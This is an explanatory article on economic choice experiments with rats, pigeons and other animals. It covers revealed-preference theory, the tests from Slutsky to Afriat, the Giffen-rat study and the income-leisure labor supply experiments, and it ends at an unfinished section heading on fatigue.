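# Economic choice experiments on animals and what they show about non-human preferences

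## Preferences, choices and the consistency axioms

Economic choice experiments on animals are laboratory studies in which an animal works or waits for food, drink or another good, and the experimenter sets how much effort or time each good requires. Economists and psychologists began running them on rats and pigeons in the 1970s to test hypotheses from the economic theory of human consumers. Later researchers tested the same hypotheses on monkeys, birds, insects, worms, slime molds and ant colonies. The results are evidence about whether such creatures have preferences, meaning rankings of options that an observer attributes to a chooser.

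*Experimenting to Demonstrate the Law of Demand* (Maloney, 2004) gives the example of a rat with 60 lever presses to divide between two drinks. A cup of root beer takes ten presses, a cup of Tom Collins mix (an alcohol-free cocktail mixer) takes five, and the rat chooses four cups of each. Economists infer that this combination ranks at least as high for the rat as the others it could have had, such as six cups of root beer alone, twelve cups of mix alone, or five of root beer and two of mix. This inference is called revealed preference, and it concerns whole baskets of goods, so it does not directly show whether the rat prefers root beer to mix. The rat used 40 of its 60 presses on root beer, which suggests that it does, but it drank equal amounts of the two, which suggests that it has no favorite. Neither count settles the matter, because both depend on how many presses each drink requires.

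The idea goes back to a 1938 article by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Economists had long explained purchases by utility, which some took to be a quantity of pleasure. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) reports that Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 to measure it in just perceivable increments of pleasure, and that Irving Fisher replied a decade later that economists should study decisions and leave motives to psychology. By the 1930s, as Samuelson recalled in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), the theory was close to a tautology, because whatever people did must have maximized their utility, or they would have done something else. Samuelson looked for behavior that the theory ruled out, and found that prices and purchases observed on just two occasions could refute the hypothesis that a person maximizes utility.

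On this approach, a utility function only summarizes choices. It assigns each option a number so that the chosen option always has the highest number available. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all changes nothing. When such a function fits a creature's choices, economists call this as-if maximization, without claiming that the creature calculates anything. Samuelson compared this to a falling apple, whose path minimizes a certain integral although nobody supposes that the apple deliberates. The test is exact, but whether a creature that passes it has preferences in any richer sense is disputed.

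### Budget lines and compensated price changes

A budget line contains all the combinations of two goods that exactly use up a fixed allowance of money, presses or time. *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats’ Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* (van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who has €160 and buys 30 apples and 10 oranges at €4 each. The shopper's budget line runs from 40 apples and no oranges to 40 oranges and no apples.

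Now apples rise to €5 and oranges fall to €3. The old basket costs €180, which is more than the shopper has. Suppose the shopper switches to 20 apples and 20 oranges. Part of the change occurs because apples have become more expensive relative to oranges, and this is called the substitution effect. The rest occurs because the shopper has lost purchasing power and can no longer afford the old basket, and this is called the income effect. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky separated the two effects in 1915, in a paper that other economists overlooked for two decades, and John Hicks and Roy Allen did so again in 1934.

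An experimenter can separate the substitution effect from the income effect with a compensated price change, which alters the prices and adjusts the allowance so that the old combination is still just affordable. In this example, the allowance rises to €180. Van Wingerden and colleagues imagine that the shopper then buys 24 apples and 20 oranges. The substitution effect therefore accounts for six of the ten apples that the shopper gave up on €160 and all ten of the extra oranges. The income effect accounts for the other four apples.

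The experimenter can also adjust the allowance downward. When root beer drops from ten presses to five, Maloney's rat could buy its old basket of four cups of each drink for 40 presses, so the experimenter cuts the allowance from 60 to 40. The rat now takes five cups of root beer and three of mix. Given its full 60 presses at the new prices, it takes six of each. The middle basket shows that the rat was replacing mix with root beer, and that the extra mix in the last basket came from being richer. Comparing only the first and last baskets would hide this and suggest that cheaper root beer makes the rat want more mix.

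Compensation matters because an uncompensated price change does not firmly test the theory. Samuelson mentions the old story of Irish peasants who depended so heavily on potatoes that a higher potato price left them poor enough to buy more potatoes. Such behavior is consistent with the theory. After a compensated change, however, the theory rules out buying more of the good whose relative price has risen.

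### From the weak axiom to Afriat's theorem

The prediction follows from the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a chooser takes basket A when a different basket B is affordable, it must not take B when A is affordable. Suppose the shopper with €180 had bought 33 apples and 5 oranges. At the old prices that basket cost €152, so the shopper could have bought it with €8 to spare but chose 30 apples and 10 oranges instead. Buying it now, when 30 apples and 10 oranges are still affordable, reverses the earlier ranking. The same is true of every basket on the new budget line with more than 30 apples. Kagel and Battalio (1980), in *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, therefore treat a compensated change as a direct test of the weak axiom.

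In a second example of a violation, a chooser has 8 to spend on two goods and buys more of whichever is more expensive. At prices of 1 and 2, it spends all 8 on 2 units of the first good and 3 of the second, written (2,3). At prices of 2 and 1, it spends all 8 on (3,2). On the first occasion, (3,2) would have cost only 7, and the remaining 1 would have bought another unit of the first good. The chooser therefore passed over (4,2), which contains everything in (3,2) plus one more unit. If more is better, (2,3) ranks strictly above (3,2). On the second occasion, (2,3) would have cost only 7, so the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. No utility function that rises with quantity can fit both choices.

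Checking choices two at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose there are three goods, and a chooser with an allowance of 2 buys one unit of a single good each time. It buys the first good for 2 when the second costs 1 and the third costs 3. Later it buys the second for 2 when the third costs 1 and the first costs 3. Finally it buys the third for 2 when the first costs 1 and the second costs 3. No two of these choices conflict, because one of the goods was too expensive each time. But together they rank the first good above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. This breaks transitivity, the requirement that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Samuelson suspected in the 1930s that one had to exclude longer cycles like this but could not prove the result he wanted. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, using a condition known as the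 strong axiom.

Most current work uses a slightly more lenient condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines a chosen basket as revealed preferred to any basket that cost no more at the time, and strictly so to any that cost less. GARP rules out every chain of such rankings that returns to its starting point and contains at least one strict link. It is more lenient than the strong axiom because it allows ties. Suppose a rat with the same allowance and prices takes four cups of each drink on Monday, and five cups of root beer with two of mix on Tuesday. Both baskets cost 60 presses, so GARP allows that the rat is indifferent between them. The strong axiom would count the two days as a contradiction, which is harsh for an animal that seldom repeats itself exactly. Most experimenters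 who work with animals offer only two goods, which makes consistency simpler to check. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) points out that with two goods a longer cycle never occurs unless some pair of choices already conflicts.

A utility maximizer satisfies GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that whenever a finite set of choices from budget lines satisfies GARP, some utility function that rises with quantity fits them all. The function must rise with quantity because one that gives every basket the same number would fit any data. The proof also shows how to construct such a function. Suppose a chooser with 8 to spend picks (4,2) at prices 1 and 2, and (2,4) at prices 2 and 1. Neither basket was affordable when the chooser took the other, so the choices satisfy GARP. One utility function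 that fits them values a basket of *x* and *y* units at the smaller of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*, which are its costs at the two sets of prices. No basket affordable at the first prices can score above 8, and (4,2) scores exactly 8. The same holds for (2,4) at the second prices.

The product of *x* and *y*, a common textbook utility function, also fits the data. Finite data that pass the test are compatible with many utility functions, and the theorem doesn't identify any one of them as the animal's own. Dziewulski and colleagues also note that if goods come only in whole units, a true utility maximizer can violate GARP, because a leftover too small to buy another unit is worth nothing. In the laboratory, this matters much more for cups that take ten presses each than for small drops of liquid.

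Researchers usually want to know how badly a chooser violates the axioms, which Afriat's efficiency index measures. *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (Varian, 1990) describes the index as allowing the chooser a margin of error. A passed-over basket counts as ranked lower only if it cost less than a certain fraction of the chosen basket's cost, and the index is the highest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. The chooser of (2,3) and (3,2) scores 7/8, or 0.875, because its contradiction disappears once a saving of one eighth no longer counts.

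### Income and prices in the operant chamber

In 1930 the psychologist Louis Thurstone asked a woman to choose between more than 200 imaginary combinations of hats, shoes and overcoats. Moscati reports that economists dismissed her answers as irrelevant to actual choice. Animals in experiments, by contrast, consume what they choose, often for months, and Kagel and Battalio count this among the main advantages of their method.

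The usual apparatus is the operant chamber, a box in which an animal obtains rewards by pressing a lever or pecking a key. Under a ratio schedule, the animal receives a reward after a set or average number of responses. In *The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats*, Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear (1999) used a chamber with two levers, each beside a dripper with its own flavored liquid. Every press earned one drop. The rat's income was its allowance of presses, and when it had used them all, the lights above the levers went out. The price was the number of presses needed to obtain 0.1 milliliter, which the experimenters changed by changing the size of the drop.

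One of their control rats, which never received alcohol, shows how the compensation was calculated. It had 80 presses a session, each delivering 0.05 milliliters, and on average used 45.5 for strawberry and 34.5 for orange. The experimenters then doubled the orange drop. The rat could now get its usual amounts of both flavors with 62.75 presses, so they cut the allowance to 63. The rat shifted away from strawberry, which now took twice as many presses per milliliter as orange, and used 22 presses for strawberry and 41 for orange.

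Other laboratories vary the work and keep the portion constant. In the experiment by van Wingerden and colleagues, rats had a fixed budget of nose pokes and used three to five of them to get two seconds at a bottle of soymilk. Maloney notes that researchers more often change the portion, since animals adjust to that faster. With either method, the rat makes one small choice after another rather than choosing from a list of baskets, and its basket is the total at the end of the session. Because researchers cannot tell a rat its budget, van Wingerden and colleagues kept the budget and the number of pokes required the same for ten daily sessions at a time, and began each session with eight trials that forced the rat to sample both sides.

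The data points in a consistency test are often averages over days or weeks, and comparing them assumes that the animal's tastes stayed the same. Experimenters check this by restoring the original prices at the end. Kagel and Battalio report that one rat's root beer consumption still differed significantly from its original level after this was done, and they suggest that the rat had formed a habit. Without this check, experimenters could mistake a change in taste for an inconsistency.

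Time can replace the press allowance. If presses are unlimited but the session ends after a fixed period, the animal divides the session between pressing and everything else it might do, and the reward per press is its wage. Kagel and Battalio defend all these translations by arguing that a laboratory need not look like a shop or a factory if it has the essential properties of the choice under study. They also concede that no single translation is correct in advance and that a different one may give different results, so a prediction can fail because of either the setup or the theory.

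An animal's choices in a session also depend on what it gets outside the session. In a closed economy, it obtains all of a good inside the session and none outside it. If the experimenter tops up a rat's food afterward, the economy for food is open. *The Risky Closed Economy* (2020) credits George Collier's group with the first study of how rats forage in a closed economy as the effort required rises. When every pellet depended on pressing, male rats kept working at unusually high ratios of presses to pellets. Closed-economy sessions typically last 23 hours a day because the animal has to live on what it obtains in them. In an open economy, a rat can stop working for a good that takes many presses and make up the loss later. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice in Rats* (2025) gives the economic reasoning that a rat with few choices should use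 them on whatever it cannot get elsewhere. A rat that presses for water and neglects food may therefore be doing so only because it will be fed after the session.

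## Demand experiments with rats and pigeons

The economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio came to animal experiments through their work with psychiatric patients. In the early 1970s they studied long-term patients at Central Islip, New York, in a token economy, where people earn tokens for doing jobs and exchange them for goods. A token economy has wages, prices and a record of what each person buys, so an economist can change a price and observe the response. Kagel and Battalio explain that they would have needed a larger budget to run such experiments with volunteer households.

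In a more elaborate token economy in Toronto, volunteers lived for 98 days at the Addiction Research Foundation. They wove woolen belts on hand looms for 2.50 Canadian dollars apiece and used the money to buy meals, alcohol and recreation. The researchers tested whether heavy marijuana smoking made people work less and found no significant effect on the number of belts produced. Human subjects were expensive, however, and those in a pilot study for the project went on strike halfway through and won higher wages.

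Animals gave the experimenters more control at lower cost. Kagel and Battalio conservatively estimated that experiments on people cost four times as much as comparable ones on animals. Testing some hypotheses also requires treatment that would be unethical or illegal with people. For example, to test whether differences in taste come from upbringing rather than genes, a researcher has to separate parents from their offspring.

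Animal experiments also had the advantage of producing data on individuals. Consumer theory describes the single consumer, but most economic statistics describe groups, and group totals can violate the theory even when every member obeys it. A rat that stays in an experiment for months can serve as its own control. Kagel and Battalio held that two to four animals of the same strain were enough to establish a result, because the animals had similar genes and histories.

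They also assumed that behavior, like physiology, is continuous across species. They argued that economic laws would be almost unique if they applied only to humans, and that any real break in the continuity would itself be informative. Economists have been slow to accept this. In *Why We Should Use Animals to Study Economic Decision Making*, Kalenscher and Van Wingerden (2011) complain that animal subjects never gained the standing in microeconomics that they have in psychology and biology. They argue that if the basic principles fail for a rat in a simple chamber, nobody should trust them for people in a world economy. But a theory of human shoppers could fail for rats and still hold for humans.

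The philosopher Schulz (2024), in *Phylogenetic Economics*, denies that animal data confirm or refute economic theories of choice. Several rival models each predict some human choices well, and he expects them all to remain in use. He thinks animal data can help establish where each model applies, provided that researchers compare many species, look for correlations with their environments and correct for shared ancestry. This dispute is about what rats reveal about people. The experiments also provide direct evidence on a separate question, whether rats rank their own options consistently.

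### Flavored drinks, food and water

In *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975) reported two series of experiments. In one, rats divided their lever presses between luxuries such as root beer and Tom Collins mix, while ordinary food and water were also present in the chamber. In the other, the rats had to press for food and water, and the economy was completely closed. According to van Wingerden and colleagues, the animals lived in the chamber and could use their presses at any time over 24 hours.

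The experimenters used an ABA design, in which the rats faced the original prices (A), then changed prices (B), then the original prices again (A). During B, the rats took more of the good that had become cheaper and less of the one that had become more expensive. When the original prices returned, the rats mostly went back to their earlier choices.

The reversal was often incomplete, as with the root beer drinker whose lasting change Kagel and Battalio attributed to habit. They could not find the conditions that reliably produced this effect. Habit should also slow a rat's response to a new price, but some rats at first took more of the cheaper good than they eventually settled on.

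Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1981), in *Demand curves for animal consumers*, then traced demand curves, which relate the amount an animal takes to the price. The curves sloped down both when the allowance stayed fixed (ordinary curves) and when it was adjusted to offset the price change (compensated curves), but only the compensated curves tested the theory.

When prices rose, the rats cut back less on necessities than on luxuries. Van Wingerden and colleagues describe this using elasticity, the percentage change in intake for each 1 percent change in price. A 1 percent price increase reduced intake of food and water by less than 1 percent, and intake of root beer and Tom Collins mix by more. The 1981 study also found that food and water were gross complements, meaning that a higher price for one reduced intake of the other, whereas the luxuries were independent or gross substitutes. These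 findings are closely linked because the rats divided a fixed allowance of presses between two goods. A rat that keeps up its food intake when the price of food rises has fewer presses left for water, while a rat that readily gives up root beer has more left for the mix. Food and water are also linked physiologically, because rats need water to digest dry pellets.

The food-and-water experiments also produced the worst failure. The experimenters rotated the budget line sharply around a rat's usual basket, making one necessity much more expensive and the other much cheaper. Kagel and Battalio report that hungry and thirsty rats then consistently left part of their allowance unused and lost enough weight to threaten their survival. The rats could still afford their usual basket, and the unused presses would have bought more food or water, so no utility function that rises with quantity fits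 this behavior. Kagel and Battalio admitted that nothing in economic theory had led them to expect it, and they considered it a gap in knowledge that further experiments should fill.

In 1981 the group also published a study of commodity choice in pigeons. *Commodity-choice behavior I*, in a later book by Kagel, Battalio and Green (1995), reviews the group's work on edible goods. It reports that animals consistently took less of a good after a compensated price increase, whether or not the good was essential. The prediction has therefore mostly held in these experiments, although the sharp rotations of 1975 suggest it has limits.

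Other laboratories have since obtained similar results with different goods. Sarbaum and colleagues gave rats a choice between two sweet drinks in one session and between a sweet drink and an alcoholic one in another. In each session they doubled the relative price of the rat's favorite and adjusted the allowance. One rat cut its intake of a strawberry drink from 3.21 to 1.67 milliliters, but its intake of the alcoholic drink only from 3.55 to 3.31. Both changes are in the direction the theory requires, and the difference between them suggests that the rat was less willing to replace alcohol than the strawberry drink. Another rat trained to drink alcohol, however, cut its intake of both favorites by about half.

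In some cases a compensated price change has almost no effect on what an animal consumes. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice in Rats* describes an experiment in which rats divided a budget of, for example, 360 presses between cocaine and periods of safety from electric shock. One representative rat obtained the two in nearly the same proportions even as their relative price changed fourfold. The rat still responded to price, since keeping the mixture constant meant moving presses toward whichever good had become more expensive. Rats that chose between heroin and safety instead took more of whichever was cheaper.

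The same review shows why it is risky to call a good a necessity based on choices alone. In another experiment, rats chose between heroin and saccharin, and the experimenters cut their income by reducing the number of possible choices per session from 540 to 18. Saccharin's share of choices rose from about 30 to about 70 percent, as one would expect of a necessity. In a separate group that could also get saccharin after the session, the same cut raised heroin's share from about 4 to 40 percent.

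### The Giffen rats

A Giffen good, named after the Victorian statistician Robert Giffen, is one that consumers take less of when it becomes cheaper. It has to be an inferior good, one that consumers take more of when they are poorer, and the income effect has to outweigh the substitution effect. The Irish potato is the traditional example, though economists now doubt it. In 1991 Battalio, Kagel and Carl Kogut published an experiment designed to produce a Giffen good in rats. McDonough (2003), in *Of Rats and Economists*, describes their paper as bringing together the long search for Giffen behavior in the real world and the newer use of animals in economics. Hastjarjo, Silberberg and Hursh (1990) had already published a similar experiment, *Quinine Pellets as an Inferior Good and a Giffen Good in Rats*, in which rats earned their daily food by choosing between levers, one of which delivered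 a mixture of regular and bitter pellets.

The 1991 experiment used drinks, and Maloney's *Experimental Test of the Giffen Good* (2002) reproduces its main results. Six rats spent three hours a day in the chamber and got all their liquid there, while dry food was always available. Each press delivered either 0.05 cc of root beer or 0.1 cc of water made bitter with quinine. The rats could therefore quench their thirst with fewer presses by drinking quinine water, though root beer was the treat.

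Rat 543 began with an allowance of 110 presses. It used 39 for 3.90 cc of quinine water and 71 for 3.55 cc of root beer. The experimenters then cut its allowance to 75, about enough to get the same total volume from quinine water alone. The rat drank more quinine water (5.86 cc) and less root beer (0.82 cc), so quinine water was an inferior good. With the allowance still at 75, the experimenters increased the quinine water from each press to 0.15 cc, which reduced the presses needed per cc by a third. The rat cut its quinine water to 4.74 cc and increased its root beer to about 2.2 cc.

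A simple explanation is thirst. After the price cut, rat 543 needed fewer presses to get enough liquid and used the spare presses to get root beer. Its total intake hardly changed, from 6.7 cc before the cut to 6.9 cc after.

The table gives the results in cc for all six rats. The totals include root beer and are based on the assumption that each rat used its whole allowance.

| Rat | Reduced allowance (presses) | Quinine water at 110 presses | Quinine water at reduced allowance | Quinine water after price cut | Total liquid at 110 presses | Total liquid at reduced allowance |
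|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 531 | 59 | 4.80 | 4.92 | 4.95 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| 532 | 80 | 5.02 | 7.74 | 6.87 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 533 | 62 | 5.36 | 5.12 | 6.54 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| 541 | 60 | 7.52 | 5.80 | 7.89 | 9.3 | 5.9 |
| 542 | 71 | 3.04 | 7.08 | 4.38 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 543 | 75 | 3.90 | 5.86 | 4.74 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

Rats 532, 542 and 543 took less quinine water after it became cheaper, though the decrease was statistically significant at the 5 percent level only in 542 and 543. These three also differed from the others in how poor the experimenters had made them. Under the rule Maloney describes, the reduced allowance would just buy a rat's earlier volume in quinine water alone, but the published figures fit this rule only for the three Giffen rats. The others received 20 to 33 fewer presses, and their total intake fell by about a third. They drank more in total when quinine water became cheaper. The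 difference between the two groups may therefore reflect their allowances more than their tastes, although six rats are too few to settle this.

A Giffen good is compatible with the theory only if the substitution effect is negative. Maloney checks this with the Slutsky equation, which estimates the substitution effect by adding the response to price and the response to income, the latter weighted by the good's share of spending. For rat 543, the price elasticity was 0.57 and the income elasticity −0.72, and quinine water took 78 percent of its presses. The sum is 0.57 − 0.72 × 0.78, or about 0.01, so the rat fails the check. Calculating percentage changes from the midpoint between two conditions, rather than from the starting point, gives −0.07, which passes. Rat 532 passed by both methods. Rat 542's result was 0.11 by the starting-point method and zero by the midpoint method. The check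 is weak evidence because its result can depend on how percentages are calculated.

### Why only crossing budget lines test consistency

The actual choices in the 1991 price experiment give a clearer but less interesting answer, because they could hardly have violated the weak axiom. With 75 presses at the original prices, rat 543's budget line ran from 3.75 cc of root beer alone to 7.5 cc of quinine water alone. After the price cut, it ran from the same 3.75 cc of root beer to 11.25 cc of quinine water. The two lines meet only on the root-beer axis, and every other basket on the new line was previously out of reach. The basket the rat chose after the price cut would have cost about 91 presses at the old prices, so choosing it did not contradict the rat's earlier choice. The rat could have contradicted that choice only by switching to root beer alone, which it could also have chosen before.

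Maloney nonetheless labels as irrational the part of the new budget line where the rat would be worse off than before the price cut. The start of that part depends on the rat's indifference curve, which joins baskets the rat likes equally and which nobody can observe. The observed choices of rat 543 fit a single ranking, with its basket at 110 presses first, the one after the price cut second, and the one at 75 presses and the old prices last.

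To test consistency, the experimenter must make the budget lines cross. At the lower quinine price, the rat would have needed about 55 presses to get its earlier basket of 5.86 cc of quinine water and 0.82 cc of root beer. If the experimenters had reduced its allowance to that number, every basket on the new line with less quinine water than the earlier one would have been a basket the rat could have chosen before the price cut but didn't. Choosing one after the cut would have violated the weak axiom.

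Maloney notes that the experimenters did not run this test. They did rotate the budget line around another basket, but rat 532 moved in the wrong direction, and the changes in the other two Giffen rats were not significant. Of the three, rat 532 had also come closest to repeating its earlier choices when retested, which makes its result harder to dismiss as noise.

The Giffen rats are still useful evidence. A downward-sloping demand curve is weak evidence of preference, since even an animal that divides its presses at random will produce one. Random choice does not as easily explain why a rat would take less of a drink because the same amount now requires fewer presses.

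### How the allowance affects choices during a session

The early experiments compared totals, so they don't show how an animal arrives at its basket. The shopper in the earlier example bought 20 apples and 20 oranges on €160, but 24 apples and 20 oranges on €180. The larger budget may have changed how the shopper chose from the start, or the shopper may have bought the same 40 pieces of fruit as before and then spent the last €20 on four more apples. Van Wingerden and colleagues designed their soymilk experiment to distinguish between these possibilities.

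The experimenters trained eight rats and excluded two that too often failed to use their budgets. At first, a rat had to make four nose pokes for access to either chocolate or vanilla soymilk, and it had 160 pokes per session. They then raised the price of chocolate to five pokes and lowered that of vanilla to three, in some sessions with the original budget and in others with a compensated one. They also tried the reverse prices. They left the first two sessions after each change out of the analysis because the rats were still learning the new settings.

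At equal prices, the rats chose chocolate 76 to 87 percent of the time. When chocolate became more expensive, its share of choices fell to 61 percent on the original budget and to 70 percent on the compensated one, which averaged about 184 pokes. The decrease on the compensated budget is in the direction the weak axiom requires. The price elasticity of chocolate was −0.69 without compensation and −0.28 with it, while vanilla's was nearly the same in both conditions. Chocolate therefore behaved like a necessity, although the rats had enough to eat outside the sessions. Van Wingerden and colleagues attribute this to the rats' strong liking for chocolate and suspect that higher prices would have made demand more elastic.

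The difference between the budgets appeared before the rats ran out of pokes. When the researchers calculated elasticity from only the first part of each session, the gap became significant at the halfway point. They also tracked the share of chocolate in each rat's most recent ten choices, and that gap became significant from the 28th of the 33 choices they compared. They overstate how early the effect emerged, but the results do rule out the possibility that the rats only added some chocolate at the end. When chocolate was the cheaper good, the difference was weaker and mostly not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

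Van Wingerden and colleagues suggest that a price difference of two pokes matters less to a rat with a larger budget. Consistent with this, a rat that had just chosen chocolate was more likely to choose it again under the compensated budget than under the original one. The rats could have responded to the budget without counting pokes, by learning over several days at the same settings roughly how much soymilk a session provides. Even so, a rat could choose differently at identical prices depending on how many more choices it would be able to make, so explaining each choice in isolation would miss part of what the rats were responding to.

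## Labor supply experiments with pigeons and rats

The rats that chose between drinks could make only a fixed number of presses. If an experimenter removes that limit and offers only one good, the animal has to decide how much to work. Kagel, Battalio and Green (1995), in *Labor-supply behavior I*, credit the psychologist B. F. Skinner with noticing in 1953 that ratio schedules resemble piecework. They treat the animal as choosing between income, which is the food or drink it earns, and leisure, which is the session time it spends on anything other than earning.

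### The income-leisure model

Kagel and Battalio describe the choice with two constraints. The first is *C* = *rW*, where *C* is consumption, *W* is the number of responses and *r* is the wage, the amount of the good earned per response. If 50 presses earn 1 milliliter, the wage is 0.02 milliliters per press. The second constraint is that session time equals leisure plus time spent working. They assume that each response takes the same time, so at a given wage, each extra second of leisure reduces consumption by a fixed amount. That amount is the price of leisure, and it rises with the wage.

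A higher wage therefore has a substitution effect, which favors more work because the animal gives up more income when it rests, and an income effect, which may favor less work because an animal with more income may choose more leisure. Either effect can be larger, so here too only a compensated change tests the theory.

### The compensated wage test

Kagel and Battalio report such a test on four pigeons that pecked for access to a food hopper. Once a bird's rate of pecking was stable, the experimenters halved its wage. They also gave it half of its usual income free, in deliveries spread over the session, so that it could keep its old combination of food and leisure by pecking as much as before.

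For example, a bird might peck 6,000 times a session and earn 100 portions, one for every 60 pecks. If it then gets 50 portions free and one more for every 120 pecks, 6,000 pecks still bring 100 portions, but 4,800 bring 90 instead of 80, and 7,200 bring 110 instead of 120. Pecking more than before would violate the weak axiom, because the bird would be choosing a combination of work and food that it had passed over at the old wage, when the same work would have earned it even more food. All four birds pecked less, as the theory requires, though a bird that pecked at random would sometimes pass this test too.

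The experimenters repeated the test at four baseline wages and with different amounts of free income. The prediction held at all but the highest wage. At that wage, Kagel and Battalio suspected that either the birds' labor supply was unstable or experience of the high wage had changed their preferences. Birds with an unstable labor supply may have had no fixed ranking to test, whereas birds whose preferences changed may have had one consistent ranking before the change and another after it. Restoring the original wage could help distinguish these explanations, but each data point in this range took about three months or more, with the birds kept at 80 percent of their normal weight. Testing a baseline, a change and a return to baseline would have taken most of a year.

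Green, Kagel and Battalio (1987), in *Consumption-Leisure Tradeoffs in Pigeons*, made the same kind of comparison on random-ratio schedules, in which every peck has the same chance of producing food. They halved the duration of each food delivery and added free deliveries to make up the difference. The pigeons pecked less and ate less in total, and their pecking fell more when the initial wage was lower. Green and colleagues relate the procedure to a negative income tax, which also combines free income with a lower return to work, because the state pays people with low incomes and gradually withdraws the payment as they earn more. The pigeons' response was in the direction economists expect, but it doesn't show how large the response would be in people.

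The result rules out some simpler explanations. A bird that aimed for a fixed amount of food would have pecked as before, since that would have given it the same total. The birds also weren't pecking less because they had eaten more, since their total intake fell. However, a small portion may be a weaker reward than a large one, which could explain the drop in pecking even if the birds weren't weighing food against leisure. If so, animals should also work less when their portions shrink and they get no free food.

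### Working more for less pay

In a closed economy, animals often work less when pay rises. Economists call a labor supply curve backward-bending if, above some wage, higher pay leads to less work. Kagel and Battalio drew such a curve for a rat that pressed a lever for alcohol, using data that Meisch and Thompson had published in 1973. At the higher wages, the rat pressed less as each press earned it more, but it drank more in total. Textbooks often showed hypothetical curves of this shape, but Kagel and Battalio knew of no earlier published example based on an individual worker. They sketched the curve freehand, and the rat may have pressed less at higher wages simply because it was intoxicated.

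A more general explanation is that animals need a certain amount of what they are working for. An animal that must have 10 milliliters of water a day can get it with 100 responses at 0.1 milliliters each, but needs 500 if each response earns only 0.02. In the essay *When is it Worth Working?*, the neuroscientist Pamela Reinagel gives the example of a drought, when an animal has to search hardest for water even though searching yields the least.

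In *Rational regulation of water-seeking effort in rodents*, Reinagel (2021) tested how far need explains the work rats do. The rats got all their water from a chamber attached to their cage, where they watched a noisy pattern of moving dots and licked one of two sensors to indicate its direction. They were right about three-quarters of the time, and each correct answer earned a drop of water. Reinagel changed the size of the drop every one or two weeks. The wage was the average amount of water per trial, including trials the rat got wrong.

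Four rats with access around the clock did more trials when the wage was lower. But they drank more when water was easier to earn, so they were not working only to meet a fixed need. Rats that stayed healthy on 8 to 10 milliliters a day when the drops were small worked for up to three times as much when the drops were large.

Reinagel fitted this behavior with a utility function. In the notation used above, it is

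*U* = (α + 1) ln(*rW* + 1) − *rW* − β*W*

where α is the amount the rat would drink if water were free and β is the cost of one trial. The terms in *rW* give the benefit of the water, which peaks when the rat has drunk α milliliters and then declines, because too much water is also bad. The utility-maximizing number of trials is (α*r* − β) / (*r*(*r* + β)). If trials cost the rat nothing, β is zero and the formula reduces to α/*r*, which means that the rat drinks the same amount at every wage. Working to a fixed need is therefore a special case of the model.

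Reinagel illustrates the model with α = 25 and β = 0.01. With these values, cutting the wage from 0.1 to 0.02 milliliters raises the best number of trials from about 226 to 817 and lowers intake from 22.6 to 16.3 milliliters. If the wage falls below about 0.0024 milliliters, the best number of trials starts to fall, and below 0.0004 milliliters it is zero. Reinagel did not test for this decline in the rats, because rewards that small would have left them short of water.

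The model describes the data well, but Reinagel based its equations on these observations and says that they do not test the theory. Four rats also worked under a schedule of two hours a day. For two of them, the model fitted much better than a fixed target for each schedule, and for the other two, the model and the fixed targets fitted about equally well. The wage changes also could not have revealed inconsistent choices, for the same reason as with the Giffen rats. Without free income, every budget line starts at no work and no water, and lines for different wages meet only at that point. Reinagel proposes giving rats some free water each day, which would allow the lines to cross.

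The experiment also raises doubt about what leisure means. A rat can complete a trial in four seconds, so even 817 trials can take less than an hour. The rat has plenty of time, so the model includes a penalty for effort. Kagel, Battalio and Green treat both time and physical effort as disadvantages of work, but an animal that works less to save effort may not value free time at all.

How long a wage lasts also affects how hard animals work. Reinagel discusses an experiment in which mice worked harder for larger drops of water, apparently contradicting the results from rats. The drop size in that study changed many times within a two-hour session, so a mouse could safely wait a few minutes for larger drops, while a rat facing a week of small drops could not safely wait that long.

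### Bliss points and minimum needs

The psychologist John Staddon proposed that an animal has a bliss point, the mix of activities it would choose if unconstrained, and that under constraints it gets as close to this point as it can. For a hungry pigeon, the bliss point might be a full meal and no pecking. At a very low wage, getting much closer to the full meal takes too many pecks to be worthwhile, while at a very high wage a few pecks are enough. The bird therefore pecks most at wages in between, and its supply curve bends backward as in the economic model. It would also pass the compensated wage test, because ranking options by their distance from one point produces a consistent ranking.

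The minimum-needs hypothesis holds that an animal first secures what it needs to survive and then divides its remaining effort however it likes. In *Bliss points vs. minimum needs*, Kagel, Dwyer and Battalio (1985) compared generalized versions of the bliss-point and minimum-needs hypotheses using experiments on food and fluid consumption, and minimum needs fitted better. In *Tests of Competing Theories of Consumer Choice and the Representative Consumer Hypothesis*, Battalio, Dwyer and Kagel (1987) added random choice, other psychological and biological models, and the utility functions that economists commonly use. Minimum needs again did well across experimental conditions and individual animals. Because these comparisons concern consumption, they are only indirect evidence for the hypothesis as an account of work. Both hypotheses also assume that an animal ranks its options, so the comparisons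 are mainly about the shape of its preferences.

Reinagel's rats fit the idea of minimum needs quite well. In earlier work, rats whose water tasted unpleasant drank about 10 milliliters a day and stayed healthy, while rats with plain water drank 20 to 40, so most of what they drank when water was plentiful was optional. Reinagel suggests that the extra water allowed them to eat more dry food, which the body can store, unlike water. Labor supply may therefore also differ between food and water, because an animal with fat reserves can work less for a while when food is hard to get.

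### Fatigue and the pattern of pay

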